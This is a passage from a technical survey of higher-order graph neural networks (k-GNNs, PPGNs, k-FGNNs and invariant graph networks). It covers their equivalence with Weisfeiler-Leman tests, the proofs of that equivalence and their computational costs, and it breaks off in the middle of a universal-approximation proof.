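Proving that a class of neural networks matches a level of the hierarchy requires the same two bounds as the theorem on message-passing networks. Some weights must separate every pair of graphs that the test separates (the lower bound), and no weights may separate any other pair of graphs (the upper bound). Similar proofs work for networks that store a vector for every set, pair or longer tuple of vertices.

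A lower-bound proof constructs a network that simulates the test round by round. The starting vectors must encode isomorphism types, each layer must give two tuples different vectors whenever the test gives them different colours, and the readout must count the tuples of each colour. The layers are the hard part, because they must encode whole multisets using only sums, products and small neural networks. An upper-bound proof is usually a short induction showing that if two tuples have the same colour, the layer receives the same inputs for both and returns the same output.

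### Message passing between sets of vertices

The k-GNN of Morris and colleagues stores one vector $f(s)$ for each set $s$ of $k$ different vertices. It starts with an encoding of the isomorphism type of $s$ and then applies the layer

$$f^{(t)}(s)=\sigma\Big(f^{(t-1)}(s)\,W_1^{(t)}+\sum_{u\in N(s)}f^{(t-1)}(u)\,W_2^{(t)}\Big),$$

where $N(s)$ contains the sets that share $k-1$ vertices with $s$. This is the basic message-passing layer on a larger graph, which has the $k$-sets as its vertices and an edge between any two sets that share $k-1$ vertices. Colour refinement on the larger graph is the set version of k-WL. Both bounds for message passing therefore carry over at once, and k-GNNs separate exactly the pairs that the set version of k-WL separates.

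The set test separates fewer pairs of graphs than k-WL. For $k=2$, it cannot distinguish the star with three leaves from the triangle with an isolated vertex, although even colour refinement can. A 2-GNN therefore gives these two graphs the same output, whatever its weights.

A set of three vertices in a graph of 100 vertices has $3\cdot 97=291$ neighbouring sets. To reduce this number, Morris and colleagues also define a local k-GNN, which uses only the neighbouring sets formed by replacing a vertex with one adjacent to it. If no vertex has more than four neighbours, as in most organic molecules, at most 12 of the 291 sets remain. They proved the equivalence with the set test for the version that uses all neighbouring sets, but used the local version in their experiments.

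The hierarchical version does not start from isomorphism types alone. It also adds up the vectors that a smaller network has computed for the subsets of $s$:

$$f^{(0)}(s)=\sigma\Big(\tau(s)\,U_1+\sum_{v\in s}g(s\setminus\{v\})\,U_2\Big).$$

Here $\tau(s)$ encodes the isomorphism type of $s$, $g$ gives the final vectors of the smaller network, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are trainable matrices. In the experiments, a three-layer message-passing network supplied the starting vectors for a two-layer network on pairs and a two-layer network on triples. The 1-2-3-GNN joins the outputs of these two-layer networks.

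For $k=2$, the hierarchical version has more theoretical capacity than the plain k-GNN, although Morris and colleagues write that the two have the same capacity. If every vertex starts with the value 1, one message-passing layer can compute $\max(\deg(v)-2,\,0)$, which is 1 at the centre of the star and 0 at every other vertex in either graph. Summing over the vertices of each pair then gives the value 1 to three pairs in the star and to none in the other graph. The hierarchical network therefore separates two graphs that the plain 2-GNN cannot.

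### Message passing between tuples

A network on ordered tuples can match k-WL itself. Grohe obtains it from his description of k-WL as colour refinement on a graph whose vertices are the $k$-tuples, with an edge of kind $i$ between tuples that differ only in position $i$. A message-passing network on this graph can use a separate weight matrix for each kind of edge:

$$f^{(t)}(\mathbf v)=\sigma\Big(f^{(t-1)}(\mathbf v)\,W_0^{(t)}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \sum_{w\in V}f^{(t-1)}(\mathbf v[w/i])\,W_i^{(t)}\Big).$$

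The upper bound holds round by round, so a network with $d$ layers separates no more than $d$ rounds of k-WL do. For the lower bound, a single network that applies the same layer repeatedly can reproduce the rounds on all graphs up to any chosen size.

The star and the triangle with an isolated vertex show why the matrices need to be separate. The table counts the equal ($E$), adjacent ($A$) and non-adjacent ($N$) pairs obtained by replacing one entry of an adjacent pair.

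| Adjacent pair | First entry replaced ($E,A,N$) | Second entry replaced ($E,A,N$) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (centre, leaf) in the star | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 0 | 2, 4, 2 |
| Two vertices of the triangle | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 4, 2 |

If $W_1=W_2$, the layer receives only the totals and treats the two pairs alike. The pairs $(v,v)$ would still distinguish the graphs, because their totals contain the degree of $v$. The set version merges the positions and has no sets with repeated vertices, so it loses both sources of information, either of which would be enough to distinguish these two graphs.

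To go beyond message passing, this network needs triples and therefore $n^3$ vectors.

### One matrix product per block

The Provably Powerful Graph Network (PPGN) of Maron and colleagues simulates 2-FWL, so it has the separating power of 3-WL but stores only one vector per pair of vertices.

Its input is an array $X$ with a vector $X_{ij}$ of $a$ numbers for every ordered pair $(i,j)$. One of these numbers is the adjacency matrix entry $A_{ij}$, and another is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The remaining ones hold the vertex labels on the diagonal, where $i=j$, and are 0 elsewhere. The network consists of several blocks, each of which works as follows:

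1. Apply three multilayer perceptrons $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ to the vector of every pair separately. These are small ordinary neural networks that turn one vector into another. The outputs of $m_1$ and $m_2$ have $b$ coordinates each, so they form $b$ matrices of size $n\times n$ each.
2. For each $l$ from 1 to $b$, multiply the $l$-th matrix from $m_1$ by the $l$-th matrix from $m_2$.
3. Give the pair $(i,j)$ a new vector that consists of $m_3(X_{ij})$ and the $(i,j)$ entries of the $b$ products.

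After the last block, an invariant linear layer sums the vectors of the diagonal pairs and those of the other pairs separately, and a final perceptron computes the output. Renumbering the vertices turns two matrices $B$ and $C$ into $PBP^\top$ and $PCP^\top$, whose product is $P(BC)P^\top$ because $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix. Every block is therefore equivariant, and the whole network is invariant.

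### Encoding a multiset by power sums

To simulate 2-FWL, a block has to encode multisets of vectors so that different multisets get different codes. If the elements are numbers instead of vectors, power sums can serve as the code, because the sums of the first through $n$-th powers determine any multiset of $n$ numbers. For example, {1, 3} and {2, 2} both have the sum 4, but their sums of squares are 10 and 8.

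For vectors it is not enough to take power sums of each coordinate. The multisets $\{(0,0),(1,1)\}$ and $\{(0,1),(1,0)\}$ contain the same first coordinates and the same second coordinates, so all those sums agree. If we multiply the two coordinates of each vector and then add, we get 1 for the first multiset and 0 for the second. (k-WL loses the same kind of information when it collects the colours for each position separately.) Maron and colleagues therefore use all mixed power sums,

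$$p_\alpha(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{r=1}^{n}x_{r1}^{\alpha_1}x_{r2}^{\alpha_2}\cdots x_{ra}^{\alpha_a},\qquad \alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_a\le n.$$

There are $\binom{n+a}{a}$ of them for $n$ vectors with $a$ coordinates.

Maron and colleagues use a theorem about symmetric polynomials to prove that these sums determine the multiset. A shorter argument reduces the problem to numbers. Given two multisets of $n$ vectors, choose a vector $c$ such that $c\cdot x$ takes a different value for each distinct vector $x$ in either multiset. Expanding $(c\cdot x)^j$ gives a combination of the monomials of degree $j$, so the mixed power sums determine $\sum_r(c\cdot x_r)^j$ for every $j$ up to $n$. These sums determine the multiset of the numbers $c\cdot x_r$, and each number comes from only one vector.

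### Why the product contains what 2-FWL needs

2-FWL recolours the pair $(i,j)$ by its old colour and the multiset of colour pairs of $(i,w)$ and $(w,j)$, taken over all vertices $w$. In the network, vectors take the place of colours, so the block has to encode the multiset of the joined vectors $(X_{iw},X_{wj})$, which have $2a$ coordinates each. The $(i,j)$ entry of the $l$-th matrix product is

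$$\sum_{w\in V}m_1(X_{iw})_l\;m_2(X_{wj})_l .$$

This is already a sum over $w$ in which each term combines the two vectors that belong together. Every monomial in the joined vector splits into a monomial $X_{iw}^{\beta}$ and a monomial $X_{wj}^{\gamma}$. If the $l$-th coordinate of $m_1$ computes the first and the $l$-th coordinate of $m_2$ computes the second, the matrix entry is exactly the power sum

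$$\sum_{w\in V}X_{iw}^{\beta}\,X_{wj}^{\gamma}.$$

The block encodes the whole multiset by computing each of the $\binom{n+2a}{2a}$ mixed power sums with one matrix product. The perceptron $m_3$ also copies the old vector, so the new vector contains all the information in the new 2-FWL colour. Summing the simplest mixed term, $A_{iw}A_{wj}$, over $w$ gives the number of common neighbours of $i$ and $j$.

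On labelled graphs, an extra block must first compute the isomorphism types, because the labels are initially only on the diagonal. Multiplying the adjacency matrix by a diagonal matrix of labels puts the label of $j$ into every entry $(i,j)$ where $i$ and $j$ are adjacent. Swapping the factors puts in the label of $i$ instead, and similar products handle the non-adjacent pairs.

Perceptrons can only approximate monomials, but they can do so to any accuracy on a bounded set of inputs. Maron and colleagues fix a finite collection of graphs, such as all unlabelled graphs on $n$ vertices. Only finitely many vectors can then occur, so the codes of different multisets differ by at least some fixed amount and stay different if the approximation error is small enough. For the readout, another perceptron turns each colour into a vector with a single 1, and the final sum of these vectors gives the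 number of pairs of each colour. One choice of weights therefore works for every graph in the collection.

### The cube of the adjacency matrix

The running example needs only a tiny part of this construction. The first block computes $A^2$ and keeps $A$, and the second multiplies the two to get $A^3$. The $(i,i)$ entry of $A^3$ is the number of three-step walks that start and end at $i$.

In the ring, no such walk exists, because three steps lead to a vertex at distance 1 or 3 from the start. Every diagonal entry of $A^3$ is therefore 0, and so is its trace. In the two triangles, each vertex has two such walks, one in each direction around its triangle, so the trace is $6\cdot 2=12$. The network can therefore separate the two graphs, which no message-passing network can do.

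A single block followed by the linear readout cannot separate the two graphs, although 2-FWL needs only one round. Before the first product, each matrix is a combination of the identity matrix, $A$ and the all-ones matrix $J$. Multiplying two such combinations produces only $A^2$ as a new matrix, because $AJ=JA=2J$ and $J^2=6J$ in both graphs. In both graphs, $A^2$ has trace 12 and its entries sum to 24. The difference is already present in the entries, since adjacent vertices have a common neighbour only in the triangles, but the network needs another nonlinear step before summing for this difference to affect the sum.

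### The matching upper bounds

Maron and colleagues did not prove that PPGNs are at most as powerful as 2-FWL. The second half of their theorem guarantees only that isomorphic graphs get the same output. Geerts (2020) proved the upper bound in *Walk Message Passing Neural Networks and Second-Order Graph Neural Networks* by treating PPGNs as a case of networks that pass messages along walks of two steps.

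The proof is again by induction on the number of blocks. The base case holds because isomorphism types determine the input vectors. Suppose that pairs with the same 2-FWL colour after $t$ rounds have the same vector after $t$ blocks, and let $(i,j)$ and $(i',j')$ have the same colour after $t+1$ rounds. Then some bijection sends each vertex $w$ to a vertex $w'$ so that the colours of $(i,w)$ and $(w,j)$ equal those of $(i',w')$ and $(w',j')$, respectively. By the induction hypothesis, corresponding pairs have equal vectors. The sums over $w$ and $w'$ therefore have the same terms, and $(i,j)$ and $(i',j')$ get the same vector in the next block.

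Maron and other researchers had asked whether layers with higher-degree polynomials would separate more graphs. Geerts shows that layers that multiply several matrices in a row separate no more pairs of graphs than layers with one multiplication, though a network may need fewer of them. A layer with $\ell-1$ multiplications combines the vectors along walks of $\ell$ steps. 2-FWL needs at most $t\lceil\log_2\ell\rceil$ rounds to separate any pair of graphs that $t$ such layers separate. In the running example, a single layer with two multiplications computes $A^3$.

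### Tensors of higher order

Maron and colleagues suggested extending the matrix product to arrays with $k$ indices. Azizian and Lelarge (2020), in *Expressive Power of Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, call the resulting networks k-FGNNs and define their layers by

$$F(X)_{\mathbf v}=f_0\Big(X_{\mathbf v},\ \sum_{w\in V}\ \prod_{i=1}^{k}f_i\big(X_{\mathbf v[w/i]}\big)\Big),$$

where $f_0,\dots,f_k$ are trainable functions and the product multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate. For each $w$, the layer multiplies $k$ factors, one for each position that $w$ can take, so it keeps together the same row of colours as k-FWL. Azizian and Lelarge show that k-FGNNs separate the same graphs as (k+1)-WL, and hence as k-FWL, for every $k\ge2$. Geerts credits them with the upper bound for general $k$.

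For $k=3$, one layer separates the 4×4 rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, which no PPGN can do. Let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ each equal 1 on triples of mutually adjacent vertices and 0 on all others. For the triple $(x,y,z)$, the product is 1 exactly when $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$ form a complete subgraph $K_4$. Summing over all triples and all $w$ counts each $K_4$ 24 times, once for each ordering of its vertices. The sum is $24\cdot 8=192$ for the rook's graph and 0 for the Shrikhande graph.

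Since 3-FWL identifies all planar graphs, some 3-FGNN separates any two non-isomorphic planar graphs. A k-GNN on tuples needs $k=4$ for the same guarantee. But Azizian and Lelarge consider networks on tuples of length 3 or more of little practical use because of the size of the arrays.

### Memory and time

The table gives the costs of one layer when the vectors have a fixed length.

| Network | Test it matches | Vectors stored | Time | Vectors for 100 vertices |
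|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-GNN on sets | set version of 3-WL | $\binom n3$ | $O(n^3)$ | 161,700 |
| 3-GNN on triples | 3-WL | $n^3$ | $O(n^3)$ | 1,000,000 |
| PPGN | 2-FWL, that is 3-WL | $n^2$ | $O(n^3)$ | 10,000 |
| k-FGNN | k-FWL | $n^k$ | $O(n^{k+1})$ | $100^k$ |

Maron and colleagues give a time of $O(n^4)$ for the 3-GNN on sets and suspect that $O(n^3)$ is possible. We can reach $O(n^3)$ by first computing, for each pair of vertices, the sum of the vectors of all three-element sets that contain the pair. The sum over all neighbours of a set then follows from three of these sums. So a PPGN has no real advantage in time, but it needs far less memory. With 400 channels, the largest width they used, one PPGN array for a graph of 100 vertices takes 16 megabytes in four-byte numbers.

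The cubic time comes from matrix multiplication, which takes about $n^3$ steps in practice. In theory, large matrices need only about $n^{9/4}$ arithmetic operations (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). OpenAI published the faster method in October 2026, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean.

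The matrix products in a PPGN block take as much computation on a sparse graph as on a dense one with the same number of nodes. In a molecule with 100 atoms and 100 bonds, a message-passing layer sends 200 messages, while each of these products adds up a million terms.

### What the proofs assume

The lower bounds need much larger networks than people train. For the unlabelled ring, the input has two numbers per pair, so the power sums take $\binom{10}{4}=210$ matrix products in the first block. The output has 212 numbers per pair, and encoding the next multiset in the same way takes $\binom{430}{6}$ products, about 8.5 trillion. For k-GNNs, the construction of Morris and colleagues needs a vector for each set with at most twice as many coordinates as there are sets, which is up to 323,400 coordinates for each three-element set in a graph of 100 vertices.

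Much of this width is avoidable. Geerts shows that vectors of constant length are enough if the labels come from a countable set, because a single real number can then encode a multiset. But the network must compute with such numbers exactly. A vertex in a graph of 100 vertices has at most 99 neighbours, and if these can have ten different colours, more than 40 trillion combinations of neighbour counts are possible. A 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion values, too few to give each combination its own code.

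Grohe describes the same trade-off for colour refinement. Morris and colleagues' proof uses vectors whose length and number of bits per entry grow linearly with $n$, which gives networks of polynomial size. Xu and colleagues' proof is simpler and covers more kinds of networks, but it can require numbers with exponentially many bits.

The weights in these proofs also depend on the size of the graphs. Separating all pairs up to a given size is therefore a weaker guarantee than having one network for all graphs. In 2021 Grohe listed as an open question whether a single recurrent network could reproduce colour refinement on graphs of every size. Further theorems are needed to determine which functions such networks can approximate.

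A network's depth also limits which graphs it can separate. The PPGN that Maron and colleagues trained has three blocks, so by the upper bound it cannot separate a pair on which 2-FWL needs more than three rounds. In *Theoretical Insights into Line Graph Transformation on Graph Learning*, Yang and Huang (2024) compared a trained PPGN with 3-WL, the test it is meant to match, on 100 pairs of Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs. 3-WL separated 60 pairs and the PPGN separated 22. Yang and Huang attribute the gap to the graphs' large radii, which mean that information has to travel far before any difference appears.

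## Linear equivariant layers and k-order invariant networks

The networks described so far imitate the update rule of a Weisfeiler-Leman test. One can also build a network from symmetry alone, by alternating a nonlinear function with linear maps on k-order tensors that commute with all renumberings of the vertices. Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2018) found all of these maps in *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks*. Networks built from them separate exactly the graphs that k-WL separates, although they are defined without colours or neighbours.

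### Weights and equality patterns

Take a k-order tensor $X$ with one number $X_{\mathbf b}$ for every $k$-tuple $\mathbf b$ of vertices. A linear map to another k-order tensor has one weight for each pair of tuples:

$$L(X)_{\mathbf a}=\sum_{\mathbf b}W_{\mathbf a,\mathbf b}\,X_{\mathbf b}.$$

For matrices ($k=2$) and 100 vertices, this makes 100 million weights. Renumbering the vertices by $\pi$ moves the entry $X_{\mathbf b}$ to position $\pi(\mathbf b)$. If $L$ is equivariant, the output at $\pi(\mathbf a)$ must then equal the old output at $\mathbf a$, whatever $X$ is, so

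$$W_{\pi(\mathbf a),\pi(\mathbf b)}=W_{\mathbf a,\mathbf b}\quad\text{for every }\pi.$$

Two weights must therefore be equal whenever some renumbering turns one $2k$-tuple $(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)$ into the other. Such a renumbering exists exactly when the two tuples have the same equality pattern, meaning they repeat vertices in the same positions. Renumbering cannot change the pattern, because it never makes different vertices equal. Conversely, if the patterns agree, we can map the vertex in each position of the first tuple to the vertex in the same position of the second, and extend this map to a permutation of all vertices.

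An equality pattern is a partition of the $2k$ positions into groups that hold the same vertex. The number of partitions of an $m$-element set is the Bell number $b(m)$, which is 1, 2, 5, 15, 52 and 203 for $m=1,\dots,6$. Each pattern gives one basis map, with weight 1 on that pattern and 0 elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a map from order $k$ to order $l$ has $b(k+l)$ weights. The bias must also be the same for all output tuples with the same pattern, so it has $b(l)$ parameters.

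| Linear map | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Vector to number | 1 | 1 |
| Vector to vector | 2 | 1 |
| Matrix to number | 2 | 1 |
| Matrix to matrix | 15 | 2 |
| 3-order tensor to 3-order tensor | 203 | 5 |
| 4-order tensor to 4-order tensor | 4,140 | 15 |

If each tuple holds a vector, the layer has a separate set of weights for each pair of input and output coordinates. A layer from 32 to 64 coordinates then has 30,848 parameters for $k=2$ and 416,064 for $k=3$. These numbers do not depend on the size of the graph, so the same layer can run on graphs of any size.

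### The 15 operations on a matrix

Maron and colleagues implement the matrix-to-matrix maps with 15 simple operations that span the same space as the basis maps.

| Taken from the input | Placed in the output | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry | where it was, or transposed | 2 |
| Diagonal entries | on the diagonal, along rows, or along columns | 3 |
| Row sums | along rows, along columns, or on the diagonal | 3 |
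| Column sums | along rows, along columns, or on the diagonal | 3 |
| Sum of all entries | everywhere, or on the diagonal | 2 |
| Sum of the diagonal | everywhere, or on the diagonal | 2 |

Most of these operations combine several patterns. For example, copying row sums along rows sets output entry $(i,j)$ to the sum of all input entries $(p,q)$ with $p=i$, which covers five patterns. Each operation takes on the order of $n^2$ steps and doesn't require storing the full weight matrix, which has $n^4$ entries.

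The adjacency matrix of an undirected graph is symmetric, so only 11 of the 15 operations are distinct in the first layer. Its diagonal is also zero, which reduces the number to six: the matrix itself, three uses of the row sums and two of the total. Later layers can use all 15, because their inputs need not be symmetric or have a zero diagonal.

An earlier design by Hartford and colleagues has only four operations. They designed it for tables whose rows and columns stand for different things, such as people and films, and so can be renumbered independently. Such a table has no meaningful diagonal or transpose. Maron and colleagues trained both networks to compute the trace of random 40-by-40 matrices. With one hidden layer, the mean squared error was 0.005 with the full basis and 316 with the four operations. Always predicting the average gave an error of 333.

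The trained networks also ran on matrices of other sizes, but less accurately. For diagonal extraction, the error rose from 0.000015 on 40-by-40 matrices to 0.015 on 30-by-30 and 0.0055 on 50-by-50. Networks trained to compute the trace generalized poorly to other sizes.

### The count on small graphs

Finzi, Welling and Wilson (2021) point out in *A Practical Method for Constructing Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons for Arbitrary Matrix Groups* that the Bell numbers overcount the basis maps for very small graphs. A pattern with four different vertices cannot occur in a graph with three, so its basis map is zero. The correct count for a graph with $n$ vertices includes only the partitions with at most $n$ groups.

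| Linear map | $n=2$ | $n=3$ | $n=4$ | $n=5$ | $n\ge6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix to matrix | 8 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 3-order tensor to 3-order tensor | 32 | 122 | 187 | 202 | 203 |

A formula in the 2018 paper confirms these numbers. The dimension of the space of maps is the average, over all renumberings of the vertices, of the $2k$-th power of the number of vertices each leaves in place. Of the six renumberings of three vertices, one fixes all three, three fix one and two fix none. For $k=2$ the average is $(3^4+3\cdot1^4+2\cdot 0^4)/6=14$. The correction matters little in practice because for $k=2$ it affects only graphs with fewer than four vertices.

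### Building the network and simulating k-WL

A k-order invariant graph network, or k-IGN, has the form

$$F=m\circ h\circ\sigma\circ L_d\circ\cdots\circ\sigma\circ L_1.$$

Here $L_1,\dots,L_d$ are equivariant linear layers on k-order tensors, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, $h$ is an invariant linear layer and $m$ is a multilayer perceptron. Since $\sigma$ commutes with renumbering, the network is invariant. In the version Geerts analyses, the input gives each $k$-tuple a vector that encodes its isomorphism type.

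In their 2019 paper on PPGNs, Maron and colleagues proved that for every $k\ge2$, k-IGNs separate all pairs of graphs that k-WL separates. To simulate a round of k-WL, the network has to encode, for each tuple $\mathbf v$ and each position $i$, the multiset of vectors at the tuples $\mathbf v[w/i]$. It does so in two steps:

1. Apply the same small network $\tau$ to the vector of every tuple. The outputs approximate the monomials whose sums determine a multiset.
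2. Sum over the $i$-th coordinate, which gives $\sum_{w\in V}\tau(X_{\mathbf v[w/i]})$ at the tuple $\mathbf v$.

For $k=2$, the second step copies row sums along rows and column sums along columns. Together with the tuple's old vector, these sums contain all the information in its new k-WL colour. The last step of $\tau$ is linear, so it can be merged with the sums, and each round needs only about one layer.

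If the input already encodes isomorphism types, this simulation needs only the identity and the $k$ sums over one coordinate. These are 3 of the 15 available operations for $k=2$, and 4 of the 203 for $k=3$.

A 2-IGN can also approximate message passing. It first copies the vertex vectors along rows and columns, so that each pair $(u,v)$ has the vectors of both its vertices and any features of the edge between them. A small network then computes the message from $v$ to $u$ and sets it to zero if the two are not neighbours. Finally, the 2-IGN sums each row and places the result on the diagonal, which gives the sum of the messages to each vertex.

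### Whether reading every tuple helps

The remaining operations could let k-IGNs separate more graphs than k-WL. To recolour a triple in a graph of 100 vertices, 3-WL looks up 300 colours, 100 for each position, while a 3-IGN layer combines the vectors of all 1,000,000 triples. In 2019, Maron and two colleagues listed as an open problem whether this extra information makes k-IGNs more powerful than k-WL.

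The six-vertex ring and the two triangles show why it might not. Suppose that in both graphs a matrix has the value $\alpha$ on equal pairs, $\beta$ on adjacent pairs and $\gamma$ on all other pairs. Every row and column then sums to $\alpha+2\beta+3\gamma$, and the diagonal is constant. Each of the 15 operations therefore returns the matrix itself, a constant matrix or a constant diagonal. The output has the same form, with the same three values in both graphs, and applying $\sigma$ preserves this. After any number of layers, the sums over diagonal and off-diagonal entries agree between the graphs, so no 2-IGN can separate them.

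Chen, Villar and colleagues proved in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (2020) that 2-IGNs cannot separate any pair of undirected graphs that 2-WL cannot separate. 2-IGNs are therefore exactly as powerful as 2-WL, and as colour refinement. Their proof checks the equality patterns case by case and shows that $t$ layers separate no more graphs than $t$ rounds of 2-WL. This is manageable with the 15 patterns for $k = 2$, but not with the 203 for $k = 3$ or the 4,140 for $k = 4$. Geerts proved the bound for all $k$, including for directed graphs, using the $k$-variable counting logic that matches $k$-WL.

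Because k-IGNs are equivalent to k-WL, they can count the same induced patterns. Chen and colleagues note that the starting colours of k-WL already determine the number of induced copies of every pattern with at most $k$ vertices. Lanzinger and Barceló's result on induced copies implies that k-WL does not determine this number for any larger pattern. A 3-IGN can therefore count triangles, but it cannot count induced paths on four vertices in all graphs, whatever its weights and number of layers.

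In 2026, Qian and Morris found a similar equivalence for semidefinite programs. Their adapted 2-WL has the same power as a variant that collects colours the way a 2-IGN layer does.

### The proof through counting logic

Geerts proves by induction on $m$ that if k-WL has not separated $G$ and $H$ after $m(k-1)$ rounds, then any two tuples $\mathbf v$ in $G$ and $\mathbf w$ in $H$ with the same k-WL colour after these rounds have the same vector after $m$ layers.

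A layer uses the same weights for all tuples $\mathbf v'$ that form the same equality pattern with $\mathbf v$. Its output at $\mathbf v$ therefore depends only on the sums

$$\sum_{\mathbf v':\,(\mathbf v,\mathbf v')\in\mu}X_{\mathbf v'},$$

one for each pattern $\mu$, and on a bias that depends on the pattern of $\mathbf v$ itself. By the induction hypothesis, the colours after $(m-1)(k-1)$ rounds determine the vectors $X_{\mathbf v'}$. It remains to show that, for every $\mu$, these colours form the same multiset around $\mathbf v$ as around $\mathbf w$.

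Suppose they do not. Then for some colour $c$ and some number $r$, at least $r$ tuples of colour $c$ form the pattern $\mu$ with $\mathbf v$, but fewer than $r$ do so with $\mathbf w$. If a formula with $k$ variables and quantifier rank at most $m(k-1)$ can express this difference, then $\mathbf v$ and $\mathbf w$ have different colours after $m(k-1)$ rounds. A formula for the colour $c$ has rank at most $(m-1)(k-1)$, which leaves $k-1$ quantifiers for choosing the new vertices in $\mathbf v'$.

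Together, $\mathbf v$ and $\mathbf v'$ can contain up to $2k$ vertices, but the formula has only $k$ variables. For $k=3$, let $\mathbf v=(v_1,v_2,v_3)$, and consider the tuples $(v_1,x,y)$ in which $x$ and $y$ differ from each other and from $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. A direct description needs five variables. With only three, the formula must reuse the variables of $v_2$ and $v_3$ for $x$ and $y$, so it can no longer express that $x$ and $y$ differ from $v_2$ and $v_3$.

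Geerts therefore drops this requirement, which makes the set of tuples larger, and then subtracts the tuples in which $x$ or $y$ equals $v_2$ or $v_3$. Three variables are enough to describe the tuples to be subtracted, such as $(v_1,v_2,y)$, because they keep more of the old vertices. (The triples $(v_1,v_2,v_3)$ and $(v_1,v_3,v_2)$ each come up twice in the subtraction, so we have to add them back once.)

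An old vertex may also be in the wrong position, as in $(x,v_1,y)$. We then reorder the original triple to $(v_2,v_1,v_3)$ to put $v_1$ in second place. If two tuples have the same colour, they still have the same colour after we reorder both in the same way, because renaming the variables of a formula doesn't change the number of variables or the formula's rank.

If $\mathbf v'$ shares no vertex with $\mathbf v$, all $k$ entries are new, so $k-1$ quantifiers are one too few. But once we drop the inequalities with the old vertices, the condition no longer involves $\mathbf v$. The multiset then contains the colours of all tuples in the graph that have a certain equality pattern, and it is the same for both graphs because k-WL has not separated them. For the same reason, the invariant layer $h$ returns equal sums for both graphs.

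### One layer for up to k−1 rounds

A k-IGN with $d$ layers separates no more graphs than $d(k-1)$ rounds of k-WL. The factor is $k-1$ because k-WL replaces only one entry of a tuple per round. For $k=3$, information from $(v_1,x,y)$ takes two rounds to reach $(v_1,v_2,v_3)$, passing through $(v_1,v_2,y)$, while a 3-IGN layer adds it in one step.

The triple $(v,v,v)$ illustrates the difference on the ring and the two triangles. In its first round, 3-WL replaces one entry at a time and finds one vertex equal to $v$, two neighbours and three non-neighbours in either graph, so the triple gets the same colour in both. 3-WL needs a second round to give the two triples different colours. A single 3-IGN layer can sum over all triples $(v,x,y)$ and count those whose vertices are mutually adjacent, which gives 2 in the two triangles and 0 in the ring.

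For $k=2$ the factor is 1, as in the result of Chen and colleagues. For larger $k$, a k-IGN may need fewer layers than k-WL needs rounds, but with unlimited depth it can still separate the same graphs.

### Leaving out some of the operations

Geerts suggests networks that allow only some equality patterns, which would save computation at the cost of more layers. Herbst and Jegelka (2025), in *Higher-Order Graphon Neural Networks*, study one such restriction for graphons. A graphon is a limit of ever larger dense graphs, described by a function on the unit square in place of an adjacency matrix. The diagonal of the square has area zero, so they drop all operations that pick out a diagonal in the input or write only to one in the output. The number of remaining operations from order $k$ to order $l$ is

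$$\sum_{s=0}^{\min(k,l)}s!\binom ks\binom ls.$$

This leaves 7 of the 15 operations for matrices and 34 of the 203 for 3-order tensors. The seven matrix operations are the identity, the transpose, row and column sums copied along rows or columns, and the total copied to every entry. Herbst and Jegelka prove that networks of order up to $k$ with this smaller basis are still at least as powerful as the version of k-WL for graphons.

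They are meant to make networks give similar outputs on small and large graphs from the same source. If two random graphs come from the same graphon, the expected difference between the network's outputs on them tends to 0 as both graphs grow. But the outputs need not approach the output on the graphon itself, because the network treats an edge probability of one half differently from a random mix of edges and non-edges. Standard 2-IGNs do not transfer between graph sizes, so *On Transferring Transferability* (2025) proposes a related change that keeps only the operations whose norm stays bounded as the graph grows.

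### Linear layers and matrix products

With tensors of the same order, linear layers reach one level less than layers with products.

| Tensor order | Vectors for 100 vertices | Linear layers (k-IGN) | Layers with products (PPGN, k-FGNN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2-WL | 3-WL |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 3-WL | 4-WL |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 4-WL | 5-WL |

The reason is the same as for k-WL and k-FWL. Linear layers sum over each position separately, so they discard the information about which vectors came from the same replacement vertex. The nonlinear function between layers cannot recover this information because it acts on each tuple separately.

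An IGN must store triples of nodes instead of pairs to match the expressive power of a PPGN. The memory a $k$-IGN needs grows as $n^k$, which *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still describes as prohibitive for large $k$.

Adding the full linear basis to a PPGN brought no clear benefit in an experiment by Maron and colleagues on NCI1, a dataset of 4,110 chemical compounds. They compared networks with only matrix products, only the 15 linear operations, and both. All three fitted the training data without error, so each could separate the training compounds that had different labels. On the validation data, the two networks with matrix products performed about equally well and better than the one with only linear operations. The network with only matrix products needed much less computation than the one with both.

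## From telling graphs apart to approximating functions

Separation results concern two graphs at a time, and the network's weights may differ from pair to pair. Predicting solubility requires a single network that comes close to the right value on every molecule. Theorems from 2019 onwards show that the ability to separate graphs is almost enough for this. With mild additions, a class of networks can approximate every continuous function that takes equal values on any two graphs the class cannot separate.

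### From pairs of graphs to a whole function

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs*, study classes of invariant networks on graphs with $n$ vertices. They prove two statements:

- If a class can approximate every continuous invariant function, it separates every pair of non-isomorphic graphs.
- If a class separates every such pair, it can approximate every continuous invariant function once we add a small ordinary neural network that combines the outputs of several members.

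The first statement is easy to prove when there are finitely many graphs. For a graph $G$, let $f$ be the function that is 1 on every graph isomorphic to $G$ and 0 on all others. A network that approximates $f$ to within 0.1 gives different outputs for $G$ and any graph not isomorphic to it.

The proof of the second statement builds the combined network explicitly. Suppose the labels take finitely many values, so there are finitely many graphs on $n$ vertices, and let $G$ be one of them.

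1. For every graph $G'$ not isomorphic to $G$, pick a member $h_{G'}$ of the class with $h_{G'}(G)\neq h_{G'}(G')$. For an input $X$, the distance $|h_{G'}(X)-h_{G'}(G)|$ is 0 if $X$ is a copy of $G$ and positive if $X$ is a copy of $G'$.
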